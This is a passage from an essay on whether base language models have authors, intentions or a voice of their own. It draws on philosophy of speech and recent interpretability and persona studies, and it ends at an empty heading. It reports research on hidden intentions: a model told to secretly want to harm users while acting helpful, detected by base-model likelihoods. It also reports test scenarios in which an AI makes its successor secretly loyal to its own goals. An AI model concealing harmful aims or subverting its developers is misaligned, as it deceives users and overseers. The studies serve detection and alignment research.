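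Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, asked whether a machine could take the speechwriter's place. He wrote before large language models existed, about systems such as a program that gives a doctor a morning report on a baby in intensive care. A telephone is only a medium, because it transmits a message somebody else composed. Nickel thinks the same of translation software, which handles language in complex ways but only conveys the message of its source text. The hospital program, however, composes its own message from instrument readings and the patient's history. He calls a source of original messages a *speech actant*, whether or not it is a person.

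Like the hospital program, a base model composes new messages, and much more fluently, but it fits some of Nickel's conditions less well. When a speech actant presents something as true, it must usually be responsive to the evidence and to the truth. It must also be capable of a kind of insincerity. Nickel imagines a coffee company paying the makers of a navigation system to send drivers past its shops. The directions are insincere because the system is supposed to give the fastest route and its makers have deliberately designed it not to. If a base model gives the wrong storage time for eggs because forum members often get it wrong, it hasn't departed from anything it was supposed to do.

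Nickel leaves open who is responsible for what a speech actant produces. He proposes that law or convention could assign responsibility to a person or company, for whom the machine would be a *proxy*. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, recount his example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The request she makes is her father's. They object that nobody is in the father's position in a typical chatbot conversation, because an algorithm generates the replies without direct human involvement. They think the idea works better for an example from Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses whatever the system issues.

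Whether a real speaker stands behind a base model's text depends on what people do with the output. An engineer who writes the top half of the egg thread and samples the rest has asked for a reply, but not for any particular one. If she wants reassurance and keeps sampling until she gets it, she has more influence over the result. The nurse appeared in one run in five, so the chance of getting her at least once in ten runs is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89 per cent. If the engineer picks the nurse's reply, she has selected the sentiment, which is part of what Goffman's author does, but the model has still supplied the wording. The nurse's reply is also poor evidence of what forum members usually say, because the engineer would have thrown the other replies away.

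When the engineer posts the line under her own name, she becomes its principal, and "I" refers to her. If she isn't a nurse, she has made a false claim about herself. If she doesn't believe the advice either, whether she counts as the principal depends on the definition. The EMCA Wiki, a reference site on conversation analysis, defines the principal as the person whose ideas, beliefs or sentiments the utterance expresses, which would exclude her. She is still socially responsible for the post, and that is enough for the asker to blame her. If she instead publishes the whole thread as a sample of a model's output, she vouches only for where it came from.

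Janus published generated text in a way that falls between these cases. To avoid writing the 2022 essay on simulator theory by hand, janus gave GPT-3 an early outline of it and later put some of the resulting passages into the finished version. The essay marks them with a distinctive text style and links to the prompt, the generated text and some figures on how much selection took place. One passage is about whether GPT is a "tool", as writers on AI safety use the word, and ends with the conclusion that GPT wasn't trained for any specific task. Janus comments that this repeats the structure of the essay's arguments about agents and oracles, then applies the same reasoning to genies.

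GPT-3 and its sampling software produced the wording of this passage, but janus supplied the outline, selected the passage and placed it in the argument. Janus is also its principal. Marking the passage shows, as quotation marks do, that the words are someone else's. In ordinary quotation that other person can answer for the words, as Ann's husband can in *Interactive Footing*, but GPT-3 can't answer for the passage about tools. A reader who thinks the passage is mistaken should therefore take that up with janus, who used it to make a point.

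The essay contains another generated passage, which janus amended. To test whether "simulator" was a good name, janus had GPT complete a list of types of AI with a definition of the word. In the generated definition, a simulator is "optimized to generate realistic models of a system" and has no objective except realism. Janus then pointed out that this definition focuses on a simulator's purpose, and that a precise one would also mention how a simulator carries a process forward in time. Janus is therefore the principal of the amended definition, but is the principal of the original only as far as the commentary endorses it.

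Neither passage fits Nickel's idea of a proxy very well. The father knows what he wants before his daughter goes to the shop, whereas janus could decide whether to stand behind a sentence after reading it. Janus's case is closer to that of a politician signing a letter that an assistant drafted, except that a human assistant would have meant something by the draft before anyone signed it.

If janus had never read the output, there would have been no such decision. Asking for a draft doesn't commit anyone to its contents, even if, like janus, they have an argument they want to make with it. The prompt needn't come from a person either. Lederman and Mahowald imagine feeding a model randomly generated prompts, one of which happens to be their request for a historical figure under a new name. They judge that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre, although no user intended it to.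 If they are right, a passage can keep its meaning even when no human means it.

Unread text can still have a principal if someone has agreed in advance to stand behind it. If a cooking site automatically published a base model's storage advice, the site's operator would be responsible for it, just as the police department is responsible for its fines. But if an engineer generates the same advice in a test and deletes it without looking, a reader can't hold anyone responsible for it. In that case, nobody has claimed that the eggs are safe, unless the network or marigold72 has a position of its own.

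## Whether the model settles on one author as it writes

If marigold72 has a position on the eggs, she must acquire it at some point in the run. The network may settle on a nurse at the colon and then write as her, or there may be no nurse until the word "nurse" appears. The timing matters to anyone looking for a speaker, because we usually think people have something to say before they say it.

### An author drawn by lot

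Shanahan and colleagues' formula for superposition also works if $s$ stands for a possible author instead of a character. The model's prediction is then a weighted mixture of what each author would write next, and the weights change with every token. In the egg thread, the nurse's weight is 0.2 at the colon, 0.4 after "I'm" and 1 after "a".

Now imagine another program, which draws one of the three possible authors by lot at the colon, keeps the result secret, and writes the whole reply as that person. It produces the nurse's line with probability 0.2. The ordinary sampling loop produces it with probability 0.5 × 0.4, which is also 0.2. This is no accident of the example. Leaving out the context to keep the formulas short, the lottery program writes a document $c_1 \dots c_k$ with probability

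$$P(c_1 \dots c_k) = \sum_s P(s) \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(c_i \mid c_1 \dots c_{i-1}, s)$$

The sampling loop multiplies its predictions for single tokens. Each prediction equals the probability of the text up to and including that token, divided by the probability of the text before it:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(c_1 \dots c_i)}{P(c_1 \dots c_{i-1})} = P(c_1 \dots c_k)$$

Every numerator except the last cancels the denominator that follows it, so the two programs produce any given document with the same probability. We therefore can't tell which program wrote a set of finished pages, however many we collect. A page that keeps to one author throughout is no evidence that the author was chosen in advance. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses the same mixture to describe base models, and explains it as first sampling a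 speaker and then an utterance. This describes the probabilities correctly, but the model need not work in that order.

### A secret choice with nowhere to go

A base model can't pick an author at random and store that choice outside the text. Its parameters are fixed, so the text so far determines everything the network computes. Chance enters only when the sampling software picks a token, which it then adds to the text. Two runs that have reached the same text are in the same state, so one can't have a nurse as its hidden author unless the other does too.

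Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, makes this argument against experiments that tell a model to choose something secretly and treat its later answer as a report of that choice. Shkolnikov showed two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". At that point every run had the same transcript. When the models later named their choice, their answers ranged over all ten options. But when the transcript specified a secret choice, the models assigned that option about 99.9 per cent probability. Shkolnikov also had software draw an option at random and left the result in the transcript. The models later preferred that option about 99 per cent of the time.

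The experiment depends on models that follow instructions, and Shkolnikov does not describe either as a base model. But the argument about identical states applies to base models too, because their sampling works the same way. The argument also gives firmer support to what Shanahan and colleagues inferred from the game of twenty questions.

The argument rules out only a choice that differs between runs with the same text. A text can still point so strongly to one author that almost every run continues as that author. If the asker had written that it was lucky marigold72 was a nurse, marigold72's reply would probably mention nursing in most runs. A model can therefore settle on an author gradually, as probability concentrates on one candidate. Researchers can ask how concentrated the probability is at a given point in the text, and whether the network represents this internally.

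### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) claimed that language models, in predicting the next word, sometimes infer a partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. It also claimed that this representation then affects the model's predictions, just as an agent's own state affects what the agent says. Much of the later work bears on these two claims.

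Andreas illustrated both claims with an encyclopedia about a toy world, made up of simple statements such as "cats are mammals". A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, and there are equal numbers of each type. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small LSTM on them, without any information about the authors. An LSTM is an older type of neural network that carries a running summary of the text from one token to the next.

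Of the articles Andreas sampled from the trained network, 31 per cent were consistent with an A-type author, 33 per cent with a B-type author, and the other 36 per cent only with an O-type author. So the articles contradicted one another, but each was usually consistent with the beliefs of a single type, much like the real authors' articles. A simple classifier given only the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it generated A-type text 89 per cent of the time.

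Andreas doesn't say how high the classifier's accuracy could have been. The following calculation is not his, and it simplifies the toy world by assuming that the A and B sets are equally large and don't overlap, that each statement is one token, and that authors pick their statements independently. Suppose an article begins with five A-statements. An A-type author would always write such an opening, a B-type author never would, and an O-type author would do so with probability $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$. Since the three types are equally common,

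$$P(\text{A-type} \mid \text{five A-statements}) = \frac{1}{1 + 1/32} = \frac{32}{33} \approx 0.97$$

The best strategy is to guess A-type after five A-statements, B-type after five B-statements, and O-type after any mixture. This goes wrong only when an O-type author happens to draw all five statements from one set, which has a probability of 2/32. The best possible accuracy is therefore

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1 + 1 + \frac{15}{16}\right) = \frac{47}{48} \approx 97.9\%$$

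If these assumptions are roughly right, the network's state contained nearly all the information that the text provides about its author. But after five A-statements, there is still one chance in 33 that the author is O-type, and an O-type author would write a B-statement next half the time. So in about one run in 66, the sixth statement would be a B-statement and the article would turn out to be an O-type author's work. Nothing in the network would have distinguished that run from the others until the software drew the sixth token. Andreas similarly writes that the model doesn't begin with a commitment to any particular beliefs, although he thinks this affects the rest of the text in the same way as if it had.

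Andreas got the 98 per cent by testing the classifier on articles that the network had not written. Each of those articles had an author of a definite type, so the classifier's answer could be right or wrong. But an article that the network writes has no such author, only statements that fit one type or another.

Andreas found a similar pattern in a 2017 experiment on real reviews. Alec Radford and colleagues had trained an LSTM on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews and found that a single unit, now known as the *sentiment neuron*, tracked whether a review was positive or negative. The unit's value predicted this with 92 per cent accuracy, though the network was trained without star ratings. By fixing the value, the researchers could control whether the network generated praise or complaints.

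He also reported failures. In one, a post-trained version of GPT-3 produced a narrator who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, but whose mother always made it for them when they were a child. No single author with coherent memories could have written both sentences.

### Kinds of author in larger base models

Researchers have since looked for representations of authors in much larger networks. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models answer questions in 275 roles, such as editor and jester. They averaged each model's internal activity over its answers in each role and looked for the directions along which these averages differed most. The main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to professionals such as consultants and reviewers, and the models' default Assistant lay close to the professional end. They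 also subtracted the average activity for the roles from the average for the Assistant, which gave a closely related direction they call the Assistant Axis.

Lu and colleagues ran answers from the post-trained version of Gemma 2 27B through its base version and found that the two versions had nearly identical main directions. They also took the axis from post-trained models and used it to alter the activity of base Gemma 2 27B and base Llama 3.1 70B while the models continued openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They sampled 400 continuations for each opening at each strength. As they pushed harder towards the Assistant end, the models wrote more often as therapists and consultants and less often as people with a religious purpose. The people in the text also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis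 comes mainly from helpful human characters in the base model, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI.

This is good evidence for both of Andreas's claims in real base models. The networks distinguish kinds of author, and altering that distinction changes who the "I" in the text is. But the altered models still wrote as many different people, so the intervention shifted the mix of authors without selecting one. One test also took its answers from a post-trained model, and the other took its axis from one, so both could have missed distinctions that only the base model makes.

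Kang and colleagues studied the mixture by comparing what base models write with what people write. Seven base models and their post-trained versions each wrote eight possible next comments for each of 1,024 Reddit discussions. The researchers did the same with the user's side of conversations between people and chatbots. They scored the results with MAUVE, a measure that approaches 1 when two collections contain the same kinds of text in the same proportions. The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97. The post-trained versions, instructed to write as the user, scored substantially lower.

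In one of their examples, a travel-planning task, the user has a private list of preferences and the planner opens by asking how the user is. The human user and the base model both said they were well and thanked the planner, while the post-trained model immediately brought up outdoor seating and COVID precautions. Across this task, post-trained models expressed an average of 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

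A high MAUVE score, however, means only that a base model's comments, taken together, resemble the comments of many people. It doesn't show whether one person could have written everything in a single comment. Kang and colleagues expect that two runs starting from the same short description of a person may give that person incompatible traits. They don't count this as an error, because many different people fit the description and each run is consistent with some of them. They advise researchers who want to keep a new trait to add it to the context, since it wasn't already hidden in the earlier text or in the network's activity. They also report that base models can lose track of a person's intentions over a long conversation.

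A longer context narrows the range of possible authors. In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) had base models write first-person life stories in response to requests such as "Tell me about yourself", then used each story as context for further questions. With longer and more consistent stories, the models' answers were closer to those of real members of the relevant political groups. The models thus stayed more consistent with one person when the text had already described that person in detail, just as Shkolnikov's models stayed consistent with a secret that the transcript contained.

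### Detecting an intention that the text never mentions

The troll in the egg thread might write a polite reply while hoping that the asker falls ill. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested whether a base model's probabilities are sensitive to this kind of hidden intention. Amram told the post-trained version of Olmo 3 7B that it secretly wanted to harm the user, but that it had no opportunity to do so now and should act helpful and honest. The model then answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier hands over too much change. Amram removed any answer that looked harmful or unusual. For comparison, Amram also collected answers from the same model without the secret instruction.

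The base version of Olmo never had to say which answers came from which source. Amram only used it to calculate how probable each answer was after two different introductions, one describing an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user and the other a neutral one. The score for an answer $x$ is

$$\Lambda(x) = \log P(x \mid \text{harmful}) - \log P(x \mid \text{neutral})$$

By Bayes' rule, this is the logarithm of the factor by which the answer should multiply the odds between the two kinds of author. A single answer usually changes the odds very little. In a related comparison between secret harm and secret friendship, one answer about a lazy member of a study group scored +0.7, which roughly doubles the odds if the logarithm is natural.

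Amram therefore added up the scores of thirty answers at a time. The base model then distinguished the secretly harmful source from the ordinary one with an AUC of 0.94, meaning that a set of answers from the harmful source had a 94% chance of scoring higher than a set from the ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Amram asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, directly which instruction lay behind each answer, and it reached 0.48. The post-trained Olmo model that had written the answers reached 0.36. The base version of Qwen2.5, from a different company, reached 0.82 on the same answers.

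Some of this success may have little to do with harm. An introduction that mentioned a hidden intention without saying what it was did just as well, at 0.95. It also perfectly separated ordinary answers from those of a model that had been told to love owls. Amram concludes that such a general introduction mostly detects that the model had some special instruction. The more specific introductions picked up more than that, since they had an AUC of 0.88 when distinguishing a secret desire to harm from a secret desire for friendship. Amram also found that the scores exaggerate the strength of the evidence, so they aren't reliable as odds.

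Amram's result concerns the factor in the mixture formula for how a given author would write. The base model apparently estimates that factor precisely enough to detect differences that neither Amram nor the other models could. But Amram supplied the two candidate authors, so the experiment doesn't show whether a base model that simply continued such a conversation would give much weight to a malicious author. It also doesn't show whether the post-trained model ever wanted to harm anyone, or only wrote as a model with that instruction would write.

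### Planning a rhyme

Someone who speaks with a purpose often knows roughly where a sentence is going. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an assistant. They gave it the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Before the model began the second line, they found activity for both "rabbit" and "habit". The model normally wrote about hunger "like a starving rabbit". When they suppressed "rabbit", it wrote about "a powerful habit" instead, so the words before the rhyme changed too.

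In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for planning in 23 open models, testing both base and post-trained versions of nearly all of them. They distinguished *forward planning*, in which the network represents a later word in advance, from *backward planning*, in which that representation affects the words in between. To test forward planning, they averaged the network's activity at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted this from the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token. This was often enough to change the rhyme several words later. For example, Gemma2 9B had rhymed "wing" with "sing", but after the change it finished the line with "a golden light".

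The test for backward planning used a second line that a model had written for a couplet. The first line and the last word were removed, and the model supplied the last word again. If the remaining words had been leading up to the rhyme, the model should return to it even without knowing that there was a couplet. All the models did so more often than chance, although base versions were worse at rhyming than post-trained ones.

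Other researchers have found less planning. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to the post-trained version of Gemma-2-2B, which also ended its couplet with "habit". They found nothing in the network that both represented "habit" in advance and affected the words leading up to it, so they concluded that the model had improvised. On programming problems, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. The base version also planned on these problems, but less effectively.

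The results may conflict less than they seem, because Nainani and colleagues looked for a representation of one particular word, whereas Maar and colleagues altered a whole family of rhymes. A network could prepare for a sound without preparing for the word "habit". Nainani and colleagues did find activity related to sounds in Gemma.

Backward planning is more doubtful. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that changing the planned rhyme in the larger Qwen3 models changed the last word, but that the words leading up to it did little to make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers kept those words and removed the intervention, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports signs of planning at the line break only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models tested.

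The network works out its plan from the text, so every run that has reached the end of the same first line has the same plan, with no hidden random choice. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, that plan included two possible rhymes at once, and the model still had to settle on one as it wrote the next line. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) describes a similar narrowing when models write before giving an answer. The probabilities for the final answer become stable before it appears, even when it is wrong.

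### Representing an intention and having one

These results make it harder to claim that a base model only strings words together, without representing who might be using them or where the text is going, but they don't yet show that the text has a speaker. Andreas asks whether his toy network, as a whole, is an agent with communicative intent, and answers "Clearly not", because it doesn't even express a coherent set of beliefs from one article to the next. In a footnote, he extends this to real language models trained on the writing of people who disagree, and attributes any beliefs to the individual agents that the model represents in a given context.

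His second claim nevertheless allows a more generous answer. According to *functionalism* in the philosophy of mind, a state is a belief or an intention because of the role it plays, including what causes it and what it causes. If a representation of an A-type author's beliefs produces sentences just as an A-type author's own beliefs would, a functionalist can say that something has those beliefs while the article is being written. Andreas comes close to this view when he writes that language models, in some contexts, have beliefs and goals in the sense in which a robot's planning and mapping software does.

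The usual objection is that a model can represent an author's intentions without having them, just as a biographer's notes represent Napoleon's ambition without being ambitious. With people, we can tell the difference by what they do. A detective who works out that a burglar means to rob the bank on Friday doesn't rob it herself. The difference is much harder to tell with a base model, because the sampling software turns its predictions into text, so predicting what an author would write can be enough to get it written.

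A difference remains when the network processes text that it didn't write. The sentiment neuron responded to the opinions of real reviewers, and Andreas's classifier identified who wrote articles that the network hadn't written. If the state of the sentiment neuron were the network's intention to complain, the network would have that intention whenever it read an angry review. A functionalist can reply that the state becomes an intention only when it controls what the software writes next. That is consistent, but the intention then belongs to the process writing marigold72's reply, and it ends when the moderator's post begins. This returns us to the realist view that the speaker is the character, and it doesn't support the idea of a single speaker behind the whole page.

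Even on this generous view, the states that researchers have found in base models are simpler than the intention Grice described, because a set of beliefs, a low opinion of a product and a rhyme on "light" don't involve a reader. If marigold72 mentions her job to reassure the asker, then by the time the network reaches "I'm a", something in it should depend on the asker's worry and make "nurse" more likely because a nurse's word would relieve that worry. Researchers could look for this with the methods they have used on rhymes, for example by changing the asker into someone who distrusts nurses and checking whether marigold72 still mentions her job.

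## Whether anything stays the same across a model's continuations

Even if something in the network works as marigold72's intention to reassure the asker, it lasts only as long as her reply. If the network had a voice of its own, something would have to persist beyond that reply and appear in both Bob's contempt for science and Sarah's praise of it. The argument that the network speaks as neither Bob nor Sarah relied on the premise that nothing marks one position as the network's own. Researchers can test that premise, but they first have to decide what would refute it.

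### What a voice of its own would look like

A network's continuations must share something, because the same parameters produce all of them. If those parameters encode a mistake about egg storage, the nurse will give the wrong figure, the moderator will fail to correct her, and the troll will arrive at his dangerous figure by adding to hers. It would be odd to call this mistake the network's opinion, because it limits what every character can say, and an opinion shows in a choice between things the writer could have said equally well. Similarly, Shakespeare gave Bohemia a coast in *The Winter's Tale* and no character objects, which shows at most how much he knew or cared about geography.

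Habits of style are poor evidence for a similar reason. A detective may trace a ransom note to a typewriter with a crooked *e* without learning who wants the money. In Goffman's terms, the crooked letter helps identify the animator, but the argument from Sarah and Bob was about the principal.

Opinions and aims would be better evidence, as long as they persisted from one imitated author to the next. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have a single persona, because the persona and the situation together predict what they will write. If the network had a voice of its own, that voice would be a persona that persisted across the documents of every speaker the network imitated.

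The training text has to serve as the baseline. Suppose that in this text ordinary members of cooking forums advise throwing old eggs away in 30 per cent of their replies, nurses in 60 per cent and trolls in 5 per cent. A network that reproduces these rates has no view of its own about eggs. If it produces 45, 75 and 20 per cent instead, the advice appears 15 points too often whoever is writing, and that excess starts to look like a view. Confusing nurses with trolls would pull their two rates towards each other rather than raise all three.

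Marks and colleagues used a coin-toss experiment to look for a constant aim, and the base model typically gave heads and tails about the same probability. A masked shoggoth could still have aims that this test would miss. Another possible sign of a constant speaker would be the word "I" referring to the network regardless of whose username came before the colon.

In the mixture formula, such a speaker would make the weights on possible authors stop responding to the text:

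$$P(s \mid w_1 \dots w_n) \approx P(s)$$

Kang and colleagues think post-training does something close to this. They say an assistant's goals still vary with the context but its personality stays largely the same, because developers want a single consistent voice.

### Fingerprints

*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, October 2026) reported that models leave strong stylistic fingerprints. In its 214 simulations of a social network, each member had a persona, and one of five models wrote that member's posts. Each persona came from Moltbook, a real platform for AI agents, and consisted of a name, a short biography and up to five old posts. The researchers swapped which model played which persona across the simulations.

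They then trained a simple classifier on the words, word pairs and short strings of letters in the resulting 145,090 posts and comments. It identified which of the five models had written a text 92 per cent of the time, against about 20 per cent by chance. It identified the persona 32.6 per cent of the time, against 2.3 per cent by chance. These scores are hard to compare because there were 43 personas to choose from, and the persona result is more impressive relative to chance. Two further checks are more informative. The classifier still identified the model 90 per cent of the time when tested on personas that were not in its training data. And when the researchers averaged the posts for each pairing of model and persona, the most similar other pairing was the same model with a different persona 92 per cent of the time.

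Roytburg and Ippolito use "base model" to mean the model that runs an agent. All five of the models they call this follow instructions and post by calling software tools, so they have had post-training. Some of the telltale phrases sound like an assistant's. GLM-4 tended to write "beautifully captures" and "resonates deeply", and Magistral wrote "ah user" when it was supposed to be playing a member of a social network. This suggests that post-training produced at least part of the fingerprint. Another of the models, gpt-oss, kept bringing up audit trails and tamper-evident records. This looks more like an interest than a verbal tic, though it falls well short of a position on anything.

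Evidence from real base models suggests that their continuations share much weaker distinguishing features. Kang and colleagues compared each model's average prediction penalty on human replies with its average penalty on its own samples. If a model matched people perfectly, the two averages would be equal. They were nearly equal in base models, but the post-trained versions had a very low penalty on their own text and a markedly higher one on human text.

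Near-equal average penalties don't prove that a model's text matches people's. After "I'm" in the egg thread, a model that gave "not" and "a" a probability of 0.5 each would have an average penalty of 0.69 on both its own samples and human replies, even though people choose "not" 60 per cent of the time. The high MAUVE scores that Kang and colleagues found for base models make such a coincidence less likely, but MAUVE sorts texts into broad groups, so it could miss a small habit such as overusing one adverb. Training a classifier like Roytburg and Ippolito's on several base models' continuations of the same forum pages could settle the matter. The classifier might well succeed in telling the models apart, since no two networks make quite the same errors, and this would show that some trait stays the same across each model's continuations.

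Constant preferences would matter more, and base models and assistants differ here too. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B eight open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled fifty answers to each. For every request, the post-trained version returned to one favourite topic much more often than the base version did, and it covered fewer topics overall. The test didn't find a favourite food in the base version, though that doesn't rule one out.

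### Pages that mention their own machine

The oldest evidence that base models describe themselves is anecdotal. The 2020 collection in which Chalmers and Askell wrote about GPT-3 later included replies by GPT-3. People who wrote stories with the model also reported narrators who interrupted the story to say that a machine was inventing them. These anecdotes don't include a count of the runs in which the model did not describe itself. The replies are also easy to explain, because "I" in a reply by GPT-3 to essays about GPT-3 has to refer to GPT-3, just as "I" in a post under marigold72's name has to refer to marigold72.

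The narrators are more interesting, because nobody had asked them to be machines. But GPT-3 had learned from a great deal of fiction, including stories about thinking computers and novels whose characters discover that they are in a novel. A strange text is also some evidence about its author. Suppose that one page in a hundred is machine-made, and that a certain kind of garbled repetition is fifty times as common on those pages as on others. The probability that a page with this repetition is machine-made is then

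$$\frac{0.01 \times 50}{0.01 \times 50 + 0.99} \approx 0.34$$

A good predictor should therefore sometimes continue such a page with a remark about the program that wrote it. The remark would be true and based on evidence in the text.

Even if a network treated a page as machine-made, that wouldn't be self-recognition, because it might not treat the page as its own. Similarly, a woman who finds an unsigned letter may correctly work out that a nurse wrote it without realizing that she wrote it herself years ago. To tell whether a base model distinguishes its own text from other machine-made text, we would have to show it its own continuations alongside similar ones from other models and see whether it responds differently.

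Most experiments of this kind ask the model directly, and the results are mixed even for assistants. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), one group found that models had some ability to pick out their own text, while another found that they chose the answer that seemed best, regardless of who wrote it. Raw scores can also overstate a model's ability. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models each judge whether they wrote a given text, and because only a tenth of the texts are their own, a model that always answered "no" would score 90 per cent.

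*From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that Ackerman and colleagues tested the base and post-trained versions of one small model, Llama 3 8B. The post-trained version recognized its own writing across a range of tasks, and the base version did poorly. The poor result is weak evidence about the base version, because the most likely continuation of "Did you write this?" depends on who is asking whom in the text.

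Asvin G. and Lindsey avoided this problem by looking for a sign of recognition that doesn't require the model to answer a question. They measured *entropy*, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is zero when one token is certain. Each of the five post-trained models they tested had lower entropy when continuing its own replies than when continuing the other models' replies to the same request. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed almost no such difference, but the replies treated as its own in that comparison came from its post-trained version.

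A second comparison used the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, whose developers released versions from several stages of training. This time each version was given text that it had generated itself. The base model again showed essentially no gap. After the first stage of post-training, a gap appeared, but only for text in the assistant's turn. After later stages, it also appeared for text in other positions.

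This is the best-controlled evidence available, and it counts against self-recognition in base models, but it isn't conclusive. The other texts all came from post-trained models, whose polished answers are probably easier to continue than a base model's. That difference could have hidden a small effect in the opposite direction. A network might also respond to its own text in a way that leaves entropy unchanged.

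The base version of Llama did respond to one trace of how software had sampled a text. The sampling software has a setting called *temperature*, and lowering it below 1 makes the software choose likely tokens more often than the network's probabilities specify. As the base model continued web pages, its predictions became more and more confident at a low temperature and less and less confident at a high one. At a temperature of 1, they stayed about the same. So a base model's predictions do change when a text is unnaturally predictable. But they would presumably change in the same way if a very dull human had written the text, so the effect doesn't identify the network as the source.

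### Chatbots in the training text

GPT-3 learned from text that people had written before chatbots of its kind existed. Developers who train a base model on today's web can't avoid including chatbot transcripts, articles about language models, and assistant replies that people pasted without reading. If such a model continues a recipe with "As an AI language model, I can't taste food," it may only be predicting what a careless food blogger would post.

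In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced the origins of such sentences using two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have published the training text and many intermediate versions. Pythia's text dates from before assistant transcripts were common, while OLMo 2's includes some. Šekrst sampled about 90,000 continuations from 66 stages of pretraining and three of post-training, and searched the training texts for the same phrases.

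The stock denial of consciousness was almost absent from the pretraining text of both families, but common in the small set of example dialogues that developers use at the start of post-training. For OLMo 2, that set has around 0.6 billion tokens, compared with about 4 trillion in pretraining. The models wrote as an AI by default only after training on these dialogues. Even then, they largely went back to writing like base models without the formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak. When Šekrst asked one of the post-trained models for its own diary, it described an ordinary human day.

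Šekrst proposes that a machine's statement about itself counts as evidence of its own truth only if it is about the machine that produces it and depends on the state it reports. Base models fail the first condition. When a base model writes "I", the word refers to whoever the text is about. Even if that is a computer, it is a computer described in the text, not the model producing it.

The models in this study had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so much larger models might behave differently. Larger base models have also been trained on more writing about language models, so they could describe their own workings in accurate detail. That would make Šekrst's second condition harder to check. An accurate description would be impressive only if it changed when the network's workings changed but the training text did not.

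### Characters that developers add

Some developers now write documents about AI characters and add them to the pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a base model's AI characters behave like the AIs described in its training text. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, about 1 per cent of the text was synthetic articles, stories and textbook chapters in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and acts either well or badly.

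The researchers then gave the models 4,174 such choices. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the system's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in only some of the questions. The table shows how often each base model picked the bad option.

| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
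|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The timing of the documents made a large difference. When Tice and colleagues trained the ordinary-text model on a billion more tokens, half of them synthetic, the rate for the covered situations fell to 0.9 per cent with the good documents and rose to 73.5 per cent with the bad ones.

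The model picked the good option 91 per cent of the time, but every question began by telling it that it was an artificial intelligence, so the results describe how it continues a text about an AI. Tice and colleagues define what they measured as the behaviours a base model draws on when the prompt gives it a particular persona. The four versions hardly differed on a test of general personality traits, such as extraversion, under the same kind of prompt. To show that the network itself had acquired values, one would have to give the successor question to a human character, such as a retiring surgeon who is training a replacement, and find that the surgeon's choices had changed too.

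Tice and colleagues tried giving good behaviour to a second character. They added about 29,000 stories about an admirable hero with only a placeholder for a name, then told the model that it was that placeholder. It picked the bad option less often than the model trained on ordinary text. However, they had also removed discussion of AI from this model's training text, which lowers the rate by itself, so the stories may explain only part of the difference. If the stories did help, training can associate good conduct with a name as well as with the idea of an AI, as we would expect if the model was learning about characters.

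Minder and colleagues went further in August 2026 by having the added character comment on the training documents. From a collection of about 500 million documents, they had another model write comments on roughly a tenth, including all those that a classifier had rated harmful. The comments average about 53 tokens, are written in the first person, and follow a written constitution of values. Each one interrupts its document at a random point, after a marker for the assistant. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters to predict both the documents and the comments.

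After post-training, a model trained on the comments from the start chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than one never trained on them, on moral dilemmas that neither the comments nor the constitution had targeted. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, while the other model ranked learning and creativity highest. In smaller models, comments in the third person did little to improve adherence to the constitution. This suggests the models had to learn how a particular "I" talks, not just which values somebody approves of.

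The comments also had an effect that didn't come from post-training. When the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a given article of the constitution, the finished model still cited that article at 21 per cent of its usual rate, on average. A model that had never seen the comments didn't cite it at all.

### Whether such a model still favours no author

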